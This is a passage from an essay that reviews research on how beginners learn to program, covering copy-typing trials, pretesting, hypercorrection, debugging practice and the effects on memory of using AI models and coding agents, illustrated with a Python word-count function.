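The effect is also strongest when people produce some words and read others. When MacLeod and colleagues had one group say every word and another read every word, the advantage disappeared. Later research found a smaller advantage between such groups, but only in recognition tests, not when people had to recall the words without prompts. So a learner who copy-types every example may remember little more than one who reads them all.

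In one respect, though, copying looks more promising for beginners than generating. To someone in their first week of Python, `def` and `+=` are much like invented words. The generation effect disappears with nonwords such as "dand", but *The effect of recall, reproduction, and restudy on word learning* notes that the production effect doesn't. In one experiment it describes, adults learned invented words by hearing some and repeating others, and later recognised the repeated ones faster.

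### A randomised trial of copy-typing

Leinonen, Nygren and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Applicability of Simple Syntax Writing Practice for Learning Programming*, tested copy-typing in an introductory Java course at the University of Helsinki. They randomly divided the students into two groups. One group used the usual online textbook. The other used a version with a typing tool at five points in the first two weeks, each just before an exercise that used a new piece of syntax.

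The tool showed a short piece of code and a box to type it in. It blocked pasting and highlighted every wrong character, such as a stray semicolon at the end of the line that starts a loop. When the copy was correct, a green tick appeared.

The researchers analysed 232 students, 125 without the tool and 107 with it. They measured how many characters each student typed or deleted in the following exercise and how long it took. The table gives the medians.

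| Syntax in the exercise | Keystrokes without the tool | Keystrokes with the tool | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing text | 53 | 55 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Reading input | 142 | 173 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| `if` | 147 | 159 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| `while` | 165 | 179 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Writing a method (a named block of code) | 61 | 52 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and most favoured the students without the tool. Including the time spent copying didn't produce a significant difference either.

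This is the most direct evidence on copy-typing, and it's discouraging, but copying could still have helped some students. Using the tool was voluntary and earned no marks, and only 48 to 71 of the 107 students, depending on the exercise, completed the copying task beforehand. If copying helped those who did it, comparing the two full groups would show only a little over half of the benefit.

Students in this course also had little to gain from copying. The course had almost sixty small exercises in those two weeks, and the smallest were close to copying tasks themselves, because the textbook gave very similar examples. Leinonen and colleagues searched the keystrokes for a classic beginner's mistake, a semicolon that disables an `if` or a `while`, and found that none of the 232 students had made it. Copying might help more in a course with fewer, larger exercises, or one whose students struggle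 with syntax.

The researchers measured only performance on the exercise right after the copying, which is a bigger limitation for the question of memory. They gave no delayed test, so we don't know whether either group could write a loop without the textbook a week later. Keystrokes are also a rough measure of skill, since a student who experiments more will type more.

### Students who choose to practise

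Other studies look more favourable. *Typing Exercises as Interactive Worked Examples for Deliberate Practice in CS Courses* (Gaweda, Deliwa and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar exercise, in which students retyped code while a tool highlighted lines with errors. Students who completed the exercises had higher exam scores on average, and those who did more of them had fewer failed attempts to build a project's code into a working program. But NC State University, where the research took place, acknowledges that the students chose whether to do the exercises.

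*Toward Finding and Supporting Struggling Students in a Programming Course* (2024) reports a similar gap for syntax drills. Students who completed the drills averaged 75 out of 100 on the exam, while the 69 students who didn't take part averaged 63. The paper concludes that such drills can improve programming skill, but this comparison isn't enough to show it, because students who do extra exercises probably also study more in other ways.

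Self-selection can also make practice look harmful. In Helsinki, students who used the copying tool took longer on all five exercises than those who had it but ignored it. On the exercise about reading input, the median time was 6.5 minutes for students who used the tool and 3.2 minutes for those who ignored it. Copying a few lines is unlikely to have slowed anyone down that much. A more likely explanation is that students who already knew some programming skipped the tool.

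### Small changes instead of copying

In *Syntax exercises in CS1*, Edwards, Ditton and colleagues (2020) tried a different kind of typing practice in a Python course. In spring, 271 students took the course as usual. In autumn, another 254 also did sets of exercises before lectures, three times a week for five weeks. Each exercise took 20 to 40 seconds, and the editor blocked pasting.

In the exercises on loops, students first changed code that printed the numbers 0, 1 and 2 so that it also printed 3, with a hint about which number to replace. Next they filled in missing parts, such as a colon, and corrected a wrong variable name. Eventually they wrote whole loops.

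After three weeks of exercises, the autumn students averaged 78.9% in the first exam, compared with 71.9% for the spring students, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The gap varied with the type of question:

| Type of question | Without exercises | With exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or changing one line, or naming a command | 71% | 86% |
| Interpreting one line | 73% | 84% |
| Interpreting several lines | 64% | 66% |
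| General knowledge about programming | 75% | 84% |

The gain was large for writing single lines and small for interpreting several lines, which fits the idea that the exercises taught syntax but not how the parts of a program work together. The gain on general questions is harder to explain, because these covered topics such as naming conventions and types of error, and changing the numbers in a loop shouldn't teach much about either.

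Something else may therefore have differed between the semesters. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to semesters and used the same exam both times, so some autumn students could have found out the questions beforehand. Edwards and colleagues doubt that cheating explains the gain, because the gap shrank to less than two points in the second exam. But that exam came two weeks after the exercises had ended, and half of it covered topics that had no exercises, so the smaller gap tells us little about either cheating or forgetting.

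Marks for programming projects didn't improve, and both groups averaged about 78% on the study's last project. But more of the autumn students attempted it (97% against 94%, which could be chance), and fewer pasted in most of their code (11% against 24%). Edwards and colleagues suspect that the exercises reduced plagiarism, which would have lowered project marks and hidden a real improvement. That is possible, but some students pasted code because they had written it themselves in another editor.

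The autumn students also typed their projects faster. On the first project, the gap between keystrokes was about 35 milliseconds shorter. Their projects were no better, even though fluent typing might leave more attention for solving problems. A fall in plagiarism could have hidden this benefit as well.

The autumn students also practised about 24 minutes more a week, which could also explain the exam results. A later randomised trial in an introductory Python course controlled for this by giving one group syntax exercises and the other extra programming problems. It found no significant differences in syntax skills or marks on programming problems, and no special benefit for students new to programming. Syntax exercises may well be useful, but there is no good evidence that they are better than more practice in writing programs.

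The Utah students also did more than copy code. They had to work out each change, and they needed at least some recall to write a loop like one they had just edited. They completed about a hundred exercises a week, whereas the Helsinki students had five pieces of code to copy in total. Edwards and colleagues emphasise that they designed their exercises so that students would rarely make mistakes, while the Helsinki tool was built around correcting them. Given these differences, the exam gains in Utah can't show that retyping finished code would have worked in Helsinki.

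### Copying the word-count function

Suppose a beginner copy-types `count_words` but indents one line too far:

```python
        if word not in counts:
            counts[word] = 0
            counts[word] += 1
```

Python reports no error, but the last line now runs only the first time each word appears. For "the cat and the dog", the function returns 1 for "the" instead of 2. The beginner compares the copy with the original, spots the extra spaces and deletes them.

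Shaw has this sort of practice in mind when he says that copying trains attention to detail and the ability to spot differences. These skills are useful because in Python a few spaces can change what a program does. But the beginner can fix the line by matching it to the original, without asking why it belongs outside the `if`.

Copying code can plausibly teach a beginner the language's symbols, where the colons go and how to indent lines. It may also suit people who can't yet recall enough for retrieval practice to work, which may have included the weaker students in the biology class mentioned earlier. But copying `count_words` gives no practice in choosing a dictionary or planning the steps. *Speaking, Writing, and Learning*, a Learning & the Brain blog post for teachers, similarly argues that speaking and writing in general help understanding much less than the thinking that comes before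 them.

In *The Big Book of Small Python Projects*, Sweigart also tells readers to type code rather than paste it, but as one of six steps. Readers first run the finished program to see what it does. They then type it out, fix their typos, and step through it in a debugger, a tool that runs a program one line at a time. Next they change the code to see what happens, and finally they try to re-create the program from scratch. Stepping through the program and changing it give readers a reason to think about how it works, and re-creating it makes them recall it.

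Copying a few lines took the Helsinki students only a minute or two, so a beginner loses little time by doing it before moving on to the harder steps. Someone who already knows the basic syntax can skip the copying and start by changing the code.

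## Attempting first and correcting one's own errors

A beginner who tries to write `count_words` in an empty file instead of copying it will probably get it wrong at least once. We can't learn much about the effect of wrong attempts from the experiments on generating words, because participants almost always came up with the right word. If a beginner mostly remembers the wrong code after a failed attempt, they would do better to read the correct function first.

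According to Metcalfe (2024), early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner and Albert Bandura assumed that making a mistake would entrench it. Research on interference gave them a reason to think so, since someone who already links "frog" with "toad" should find it harder to link "frog" with "pond". *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) cites a 1965 experiment in which people who gave a wrong answer on one test repeated it on later ones.

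Findings like this encouraged "errorless learning", in which teachers arrange practice so that learners rarely make mistakes. It seems to help some groups of patients, and Edwards and colleagues designed their syntax exercises along similar lines. But errors seem much less harmful in experiments where learners see the right answer after making a mistake.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

Pretesting means trying to answer a question before seeing the answer, usually getting it wrong, and then studying the correct answer. In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) tested it in an experiment where guessing left less time to study the answer. People learned 60 pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". They saw half of the pairs complete for 13 seconds each. For the other half, they saw only the first word for eight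 seconds while they tried to guess the second, and then the complete pair for five seconds.

About 97% of the guesses were wrong, and the researchers left the correct ones out of the scoring. People still recalled more of the pairs they had guessed at, even though they had seen the right answer for less than half as long. The advantage also appeared on a test 24 hours later.

The result was weaker with facts. The researchers made up questions such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?", so nobody could know the answer. People who guessed first remembered more answers than people who saw the question and answer for the same time without guessing, but only as many as people who saw them for more than twice as long.

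Kornell and colleagues think that trying to guess the word paired with "frog" brings related ideas to mind, and that people can connect "pond" to "frog" more easily while those ideas are active. Guessing may also make people curious, or show them what they don't know, so that they pay more attention to the answer.

If guessing helps because it makes ideas active, it should help more when the answer follows quickly. Hays and colleagues tested this with 70 students. When the complete pair appeared immediately after the guess, students later recalled more of the guessed pairs than of pairs they had seen twice in a row. When it appeared about nine and a half minutes after the guess, they recalled fewer of the guessed pairs than of pairs they had seen twice, nine and a half minutes apart. In a second experiment, guessing and then seeing the answer after a delay was no better than seeing the answer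 once without guessing.

A late correction can still help. Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *The Pretesting Effect*, delayed the answers by 24 hours in one experiment and 48 hours in another, and guessing still led to better recall than reading. Immediate answers worked better, though, so a learner who has attempted `count_words` has little reason to wait until the next day to check it.

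Wrong guesses also seem more likely to help when they are related to the right answer, as Huelser and Metcalfe found in 2012. But this may not be essential. In *The benefits of impossible tests* (Seabrooke, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), people guessed the English meanings of Finnish words they had never seen, and later recognised the right meanings better than if they had only studied them. However, that was a recognition test, and a programmer has to produce code. A beginner who knows what a dictionary data structure is might guess that a new word in it needs a starting value and pick the wrong one, but someone who has never seen one can hardly make a guess close enough to be useful.

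### Searching for the answer in a longer text

Programmers who look something up usually have to find the answer in a page of documentation or a tutorial. *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning* (Hausman and Rhodes, 2018) describes a set of experiments by Richland, Kornell and Kao that is closer to this situation. People tried to answer questions about colour blindness caused by brain damage and then read a two-page text on it. They later did better on those questions than people who had spent the extra time reading, even though all of their first answers had been wrong.

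St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Guessing as a learning intervention*, pooled studies in which people answered questions before studying a text or lecture. The average benefit was g = 0.54 for the material the questions covered, but only 0.04 for the rest of the text or lecture. The most popular explanation is that the questions direct people's attention to the parts that answer them.

So someone who tries to keep a count for each word, fails, and then reads a chapter on dictionaries should remember how to store a count. They probably won't remember more of the rest of the chapter than someone who only read it.

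### Why people correct confident mistakes

A beginner might fill the gap in `count_words` with `counts[word] = 1`, sure that this is right because a new word has occurred once. But the next line adds 1, so every count comes out one too high. A firm belief like this might seem harder to correct than a wild guess.

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, explain that they expected this too when they ran an experiment in 2001. People answered general-knowledge questions, rated how confident they were in each answer, and saw the right answer whenever they were wrong. On a later test, they corrected 61% of the errors they had made with low confidence, 81% of those with medium confidence, and 87% of those with high confidence. This is the hypercorrection effect. The figures come from only 23 people, because few participants made suitable errors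 at all three levels. (Answers that people felt sure of were usually right.)

Surprise is one likely reason. In the 2006 experiments, people listened for tones while the right answers were on the screen. They missed more tones when the answer contradicted something they had been sure of, presumably because they were paying more attention to the answer. When retested later, they also tended to do better on the questions where they had missed a tone.

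Another reason is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know. Someone who is sure that Toronto is the capital of Canada has probably heard of Ottawa, so they only need to connect a familiar name to the question. A beginner who writes `counts[word] = 1` is in a similar position if they understand what the line does and are wrong only about the number.

People often remember an error after correcting it. When people in the 2001 experiment could write down three answers on the later test, they included their original mistake for 77% of the confident errors, compared with 51% of the unsure ones. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh found that after a week people were still more likely to correct confident errors than unsure ones, but that the confident errors also tended to come back. The beginner who changes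 the 1 to a 0 today could easily type 1 again next month.

### Trying a programming problem before looking it up

In an experiment published in 2021, Giebl and four colleagues tested pretesting with programming. *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (Giebl, 2023) describes it in full. The participants were 240 undergraduates, mostly women, at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers excluded anyone who had taken a programming course, but 92 of the participants had seen some code before, for example in a statistics course. The other 148 had no such experience.

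All the students first read short lessons on a simplified form of Python. The lessons covered storing and replacing a value, `if` statements, and `for` loops, with examples that handled one thing at a time, such as checking whether a student called Peter had passed an exam. Then the students got a harder problem, writing code to sort a whole class into groups by exam grade. This required lists, which the lessons hadn't covered.

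Half the students had to work on the problem for at least four minutes before they could search for help, and then had six minutes to read what they found. The other half could search almost immediately and had ten minutes to read. The search engine was fake and sent everyone to the same page, so nobody could gain from being better at searching. The page explained lists with a similar problem, in which a police officer sorts drivers' speeds into warnings, tickets and arrests.

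Nobody solved the problem before searching. On a scale of 0 to 8, attempts averaged 2.6 for students with some experience and 1.5 for students with none. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, everyone took a 29-question multiple-choice test. Each question asked them to pick the right code for a small new task. The students who had tried first averaged 56%, and those who had searched right away averaged 50% (d = 0.31).

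| Students | Material in the question | Tried the problem first | Searched right away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experience | Lessons before the problem | 64% | 53% |
| Some experience | Page they found by searching | 64% | 57% |
| No experience | Lessons before the problem | 49% | 47% |
| No experience | Page they found by searching | 47% | 44% |

Trying first seems to have helped mainly the students with some experience, who gained about 9 points overall, while the others gained about 2. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that complete beginners get nothing from trying first. If the difference is real, it may be because beginners need some knowledge to make a useful attempt.

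The more experienced students also gained more on the lessons they had already read (11 points) than on the new page (7 points, which just missed statistical significance). Pretesting can't explain the gain on the lessons, because the students had studied them before attempting the problem. A better explanation is that working on the problem made them recall the lessons, which is retrieval practice. Much of the benefit of trying before searching may therefore come from using what one already knows.

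Each question had only three options, so someone who guessed throughout would score about 33%. The students without experience didn't score far above that, which makes a difference hard to detect. The test also came too soon to measure retention.

Giebl's later experiments used trivia questions instead of code. Again, students who guessed before searching the internet remembered more answers than those who searched immediately. But 81% of participants said they normally search without thinking first. People may avoid guessing because they expect to fail. In a study by Vaughn and Kornell that Giebl describes, learners who could either restudy word pairs or test themselves mostly chose to restudy. When they could get a few letters of the answer as a hint, they preferred to test themselves, and they learned as much as from tests without hints.

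### Productive failure

Giebl's students struggled for a few minutes, but in productive failure, a teaching method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students may spend most of a lesson on a problem they haven't yet learned to solve, trying as many approaches as they can think of. The teacher then explains the standard method, often by comparing it with the students' attempts. Researchers usually compare these students with others who get the explanation first and work on problems afterwards. Both groups solve problems, so the comparison tests whether the order matters, not whether students should attempt problems.

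In 2021 Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies of this kind and found an average advantage of g = 0.36 (plausible range 0.20 to 0.51) for starting with the problem. The advantage was larger in studies that followed Kapur's design closely. Children in second to fifth grade, however, did better on average when they started with the explanation.

Sweller and other supporters of cognitive load theory doubt that beginners should start with the problem. In 2020 Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller published two randomised experiments in which Year 5 pupils learned about energy-efficient lighting. In the first, pupils who started with the explanation did better on problems like the ones they had practised, and equally well on less familiar ones. In the second, which used more complex material, pupils who started with the explanation did better on both kinds of problem. Research on worked examples also counts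 against trying a problem before seeing an example.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pupils in the lighting experiments were about ten years old, within the age range where Sinha and Kapur also found an advantage for explaining first. Part of the average benefit of 0.36 could come from better discussion rather than the early struggle, since some teachers discussed students' own attempts only with the group that had started with the problem.

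Attempting the problem first would probably best suit a programmer who understands loops and dictionaries but has never combined them. They could try `count_words` for ten minutes before reading a solution.

### Debugging the word-count function

In most of these experiments, somebody shows the learner the right answer. A programmer with a bug often has to find it. Here is the function as the confident beginner wrote it:

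```python
def count_words(text):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.split():
        if word not in counts:
            counts[word] = 1
        counts[word] += 1
    return counts
```

The beginner runs the function on "the cat and the dog", expecting 2 for "the" and 1 for each of the other words, but it returns 3 for "the" and 2 for each of the others. Python reports no error, so the beginner notices the mistake only because they had predicted the result. If they had tried the function on a novel, with no idea how often each word occurs, they would probably have accepted the counts.

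Next they look for the cause and consider whether the loop goes through the text twice. That would explain why "cat" has a count of 2, but "the" would then have 4, and it has 3. Each count is too high by exactly one, however often the word occurs, so the fault must be in something that happens once per distinct word. Only the line under the `if` fits. The beginner traces "cat" by hand and sees the code set its count to 1 and then immediately add another 1.

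They first try deleting `counts[word] += 1`. If they test the function on "cat dog", both counts are right and it seems to work. But on "the cat and the dog", it now returns 1 for "the", because nothing adds to a word's count after its first occurrence. So they put the line back, change the starting value to 0, and run both texts again. All the counts are now right.

Fixing this bug involved several activities that help memory in simpler experiments. The beginner predicted an output, as Tucker's students did, and was surprised when a prediction they had been sure of turned out to be wrong. To find the cause, they had to recall what `+=` does and when the code under an `if` runs. Then they had to come up with a new line, and they got immediate feedback on it.

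It's reasonable to expect programmers who debug the function themselves to remember why the count starts at 0, but no experiment so far shows how much each step of debugging contributes. Programmers can also easily skip the steps that seem most useful. A beginner who tries different numbers until the output looks right fixes the bug without working out its cause. Someone who pastes the function into an AI model and asks for a corrected version gets the answer after a failed attempt, which is closer to pretesting than to debugging. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers without AI ran into more errors and so had more opportunities to debug, but we can't tell from that alone how much they learned from those errors.

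### Learning to find bugs

Practising debugging should also make programmers better at it, but practice alone may be a slow way to learn. Zhang and colleagues gave 44 computer science students C# programs, most of them a few hundred lines long, that ran but produced wrong results because of one faulty statement in each. The students practised once a week for four weeks.

One group worked without instructions, a second got general guidelines, and a third got concrete steps that could apply to any program. The fourth group's instructions also showed how to carry out the steps on the particular code they were given. After one session, the fourth group found 80% of the faults, in about 13 minutes each. The other groups found between 20% and 44% and took about twice as long. Three weeks after the last practice session, the fourth group still found 80%.

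With only about 11 students per group, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference in results was large even though all four groups spent time hunting for bugs. The finding resembles the one about worked examples, since beginners seem to learn a method faster when they see it applied to a real case. A teacher could show students how to trace "cat" through the faulty `count_words` before asking them to find a different bug alone.

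The students also knew that each program contained exactly one deliberately planted fault. Programmers who debug their own code don't know how many faults it has, but they know what they meant each line to do.

### One's own errors and other people's

Metcalfe and Xu (2017), in *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, tested whether it matters who makes the mistake. They asked groups of three people on a video call 90 general-knowledge questions. For two-thirds of the questions, one person had to answer aloud, and then everyone heard the right answer. For the rest, the experimenter read out both the question and the answer.

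People later remembered more of the right answers to questions they had answered themselves than to questions someone else had answered. In a second experiment, with the test a week later, people remembered the right answer more often even when their own answer had been wrong, by roughly 17 percentage points. But people who had given no answer remembered the right one no better than those who had listened to someone else answer. This suggests that a beginner who is stuck is better off writing a wrong line than writing nothing, as long as they then find out what is right.

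Errors that people are forced to make can even harm their memory. Metcalfe and Xu describe an experiment by Grimaldi and Karpicke in which some people guessed freely and others had to complete a wrong word from its first letters. People remembered the right answers better after making their own wrong guesses, but worse after being forced into an error. This may be because a person's own guess comes from what they already know, so the correction applies to something they believed.

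That reasoning would also apply to code. The bug exposed the beginner's misconception that a count should start at 1. Another learner asked to repair the same function may never have had that misconception, so they may find the fault quickly and have nothing to correct in their own understanding. The same is true of many bugs in AI-generated code, which the person fixing them didn't write.

But repairing code takes much more thought than listening to someone else's wrong answer. Teachers apply this idea with erroneous examples, which are worked examples with deliberate mistakes for students to find, explain and fix. In 2015 McLaren, Adams and Mayer published an experiment in which 390 middle-school students learned about decimals, either from erroneous examples or by solving the same problems themselves. Both groups got feedback and did equally well on an immediate test, but on a test a week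 later the students who had fixed other people's mistakes did better (d = 0.33).

Erroneous examples also let a teacher choose the mistakes. A faulty version of `count_words` makes students think about what happens when the count starts at 1 or when `counts = {}` is inside the loop, which they never have to do if they write the function correctly at the first attempt. If they first predict the faulty version's output, they may also discover a misconception that their own code didn't reveal.

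Researchers have studied learning from one's own errors much more than learning from other people's. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) notes that nobody had previously pooled the evidence on other people's errors. There is even less evidence on programming. Metcalfe and Xu used trivia, McLaren and colleagues used decimals, and Zhang's students located faults but did not repair them or work on their own code.

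A fair experiment would have to give both groups the same bugs, because people's own bugs may be easier or harder than the ones a teacher invents. Researchers could pair learners who have each written a faulty `count_words`. In half of the pairs, learners would repair their own function, and in the other half they would swap. Everyone would have the same amount of time and would see a correct version at the end. A few weeks later, they would write the function again without help and repair a new program. If the learners who had repaired their own code did better at both tasks, the choice of bugs or extra practice could not easily explain the benefit.

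## Whether prompting an AI and reading its code counts as passive reading

One beginner who gets a `count_words` function from an AI model may test it, explain it or change it, while another pastes it in without reading it. The premise that working from AI output is close to reading can't describe both equally well.

### Six ways to use the same code

Suppose the AI model returns the familiar version of `count_words`, with its loop and dictionary. What the learner practises depends on what they do next:

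| What the learner does | What they generate | What they retrieve | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it unread | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Skims it | Very little | Whatever the code happens to bring to mind | Only something that looks odd |
| Reviews it for faults | Test cases and suspicions | What the function should do, and what each line does | Mistakes in the AI's code |
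| Predicts its output | The output | How the loop and `+=` work | Their own wrong prediction |
| Explains it | A reason for each line | What a dictionary is and why a count starts at 0 | Gaps in their explanation, if they check it |
| Modifies it | The new or changed lines | The syntax for those lines | Their own mistakes in the change |

Programmers who accept AI-generated code without reading it do less than the readers in the word experiments, so research on reading probably overestimates how much they will remember. Programmers who skim the code are more like those readers.

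Reviewing code is harder to classify as active or passive. To decide whether `counts[word] = 0` is right by reading it, a reviewer has to recall what the next line does and work out the count for a new word. But they can skip this reasoning if they run the function on one sentence and see the right counts.

Predicting, explaining and modifying all make the learner produce something. Tucker's students learned to write code at least as well by predicting output as by writing. Explaining helps only if the learner does it, because an explanation from the AI model is more text to read. In the web game experiment, Balepur and colleagues sorted the agent users' prompts into four kinds. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average on the comprehension questions, 64%, though they may have asked because they were already lost.

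### Leaving the remembering to a machine

Using an AI model to write code is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid, such as notes or a calendar. People do this even when they don't need to. Giebl cites research by Storm and colleagues in which people went online to look up answers they already knew, even when they had to get up or use an outdated device to do it. Each time, they missed a chance to practise recalling the answer.

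The best-known experiments on offloading are in *Google Effects on Memory*, by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011). In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled more of them, and telling people to try to remember made no difference.

The British Psychological Society pointed out that the research didn't involve the internet and that writing the statements in a notebook might have had the same effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they had reason to trust the saving process.

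A different experiment by Sparrow's team has replicated less well. After hard trivia questions, people took longer to name the colour of computer-related words such as "browser", supposedly because the questions had made them think of searching online. A 2018 project that repeated 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* found no significant effect of this kind. Another replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, had a similar result. These failures don't count against the result on saved statements, because the task was different.

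Even if that result is right, it doesn't explain why writing code would be better for memory than prompting for it. Code stays in the file whoever wrote it, so both beginners can expect to find `count_words` there next week. Sparrow's participants only handed over storing information, whereas someone who has an AI model write a function also hands over the work of producing it.

Glass and Kang (2020) studied something closer to this second kind of offloading. They compared homework and exam answers from 2,433 students in 12 college lecture courses over eleven years. The homework asked about the next day's lesson, so students who answered it unaided were often guessing, as in the pretesting experiments. The exam later tested the same facts. The share of students who did better on the homework than on the exam rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017.

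In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang asked students how they did their homework. Students who came up with their own answers tended to benefit from the homework, while those who copied answers from elsewhere didn't. Glass told Science News Explores that this was "not a huge effect" (*You should guess answers to your homework before searching online*). Sean Kang, a learning researcher who wasn't involved in the study, noted that students chose whether to copy. Students may also have become more distracted or studied less over the years.

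Another weakness of the measure is that copying raises a student's homework mark, so a copier can score higher on the homework than on the exam even if they learned as much as everyone else.

*PAUSE* (2026) describes a more recent analysis that deals with some of these problems. It covered 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised retention questions. If students had just become more distracted, they should have spent less time on the other problems too. But the analysis is observational, so it can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment could.

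### Quoting an essay written with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025) tested whether people remember text they have just produced with AI. Fifty-four people wrote short essays in 20 minutes, one group with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Minutes later, an interviewer asked each person to quote a sentence from their essay. Of the 18 ChatGPT users, 15 struggled to quote anything, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

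At the second session, people knew the question was coming, and the gap nearly closed. 14 of the ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly, compared with 16 people in each of the other groups. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes a similar pattern in three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people. Offloading improved people's performance but lowered their scores on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test and had to offload, this disadvantage almost disappeared.

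So people can remember text they didn't compose if they have a reason to, although this is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's finding that telling people to remember made no difference. Kosmyna's participants may just have memorised one sentence for the interviewer.

Kosmyna's team also recorded electrical activity in the brain and found the weakest connectivity among ChatGPT users. They called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt", and the study got a lot of attention for it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the study that the brain evidence is weak. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people, but only 18 came to the final session, when people switched between ChatGPT and no tools. The brain measure counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity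 overall. Kosmyna's paper also reports one of the quoting results from the final session in opposite directions in two places.

The quoting gap in the first session is too large to dismiss as chance, but it concerns memory for wording, and Stanković and colleagues point out that understanding matters more for learning. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report the results. The search engine users had outside help but composed their own essays, and they could quote them as well as people with no tools.

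### What a prompter produces

People who prompt an AI write the request and read the code. Slamecka and Graf's students remembered rhymes better when they generated them than when they read them, but they remembered the cue words no better. By the same logic, writing a prompt should help someone remember the request more than the code the AI returns.

How much this helps depends on the prompt. One beginner might write "count how often each word occurs in this text". Another might ask for a function that splits the text into words, loops through them, and keeps the counts in a dictionary, starting each new word at 0 and adding 1 every time it appears. The longer prompt is much like the subgoal labels in the annotated version of `count_words`. The beginner who wrote it has worked out the whole plan and left only the syntax to the AI model. A week later, that beginner should be able to explain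 the function and perhaps rebuild it slowly, while the one who wrote the short prompt may remember only that it counted words.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, separated ideas from wording in this way, though not with code. They asked 184 people for five ideas, each a few words long, on each of a set of problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants later wrote a sentence on every idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, pasting in its answers. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen.

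| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered working on it | Correctly said where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 98% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Person | 97% | 38% |
| Person | Chatbot | 95% | 64% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 88% | 79% |

When the chatbot wrote the sentence, people were more likely to remember working on it if the idea had been their own (95% versus 88%). This supports treating prompting as partial generation. But recognising a sentence is much easier than recalling code, and each participant worked in all four conditions, a design that tends to make generation effects look larger.

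People also usually misremembered a chatbot's idea as their own when they had written the sentence about it themselves. The test showed only the sentence, so they probably recognised their writing and assumed the idea was theirs too. A programmer who writes their own code from an AI model's plan could likewise come to believe that they had devised the plan, and overestimate what they could design alone.

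Among experiments with programmers, Oertel's comes closest to showing what prompting adds. Its 35 participants wrote one small Java program themselves, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs. Participants found 89% of the faults in their own code, 80% in the code they had prompted for, and 67% in the code they had never seen. They reported remembering the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own program and 34% of those they found in the prompted one.

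So people know code they have prompted for better than a stranger's code, but not as well as their own. The experiment doesn't settle whether prompting is better than reading, because nobody studied finished code for as long as the others spent prompting. The chatbot was also fairly weak. When the researchers gave it only the description of one of the three tasks, it failed on the first attempt all ten times. Participants may have learned the code partly by dealing with the chatbot's mistakes, and a better model would leave them less to do.

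### When an agent does the work

With a coding agent, the user may never open the file. They ask for a word counter and try it on "the cat and the dog", expecting 2 for "the". If it shows 3, they can tell the agent, which finds and fixes the cause. The user has recalled what the function should do and noticed that it didn't. But they haven't traced the loop or worked out why a count should start at 0, which is most of what the earlier beginner had to do when debugging.

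Many of the students in the web game experiment worked roughly this way. They could try out the game as they went, and some felt no need to look at the agent's changes. One said, "I didn't have to think at all."

Few of them put much thought into their prompts either. About 79% of the prompts copied a requirement from the task description. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students, including some of the 25, turned requirements into technical instructions, such as which element of the page should show a message. They averaged 74%, although the two groups had scored about the same on an earlier web programming test. But the researchers had already written the specification. Programmers with their own projects have to decide what they want, so they probably generate more than these students did.

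How students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, and the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the file-by-file reviewers had known more to begin with, averaging 71% on the earlier test against the other group's 60%. Their 78% was still below the average for students who had written their own code with a more limited chatbot. With groups this small, the comparison is only weak evidence that careful review helps but doesn't fully replace writing code.

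### When reviewing could teach as much as writing

There's a good case that working with AI code can be demanding and instructive. A reviewer has to follow someone else's reasoning and imagine how it might fail. They also see techniques they wouldn't have thought of. Asked to count words, an AI model might well return this:

```python
from collections import Counter

def count_words(text):
    return Counter(text.split())
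```

`Counter` is a ready-made dictionary for counting things. A beginner who writes their own counting loop every time may not discover it for months. If the AI model handles the details, a programmer also has more time to decide what the program should do and how its parts should fit together, which may be more worth remembering than syntax.

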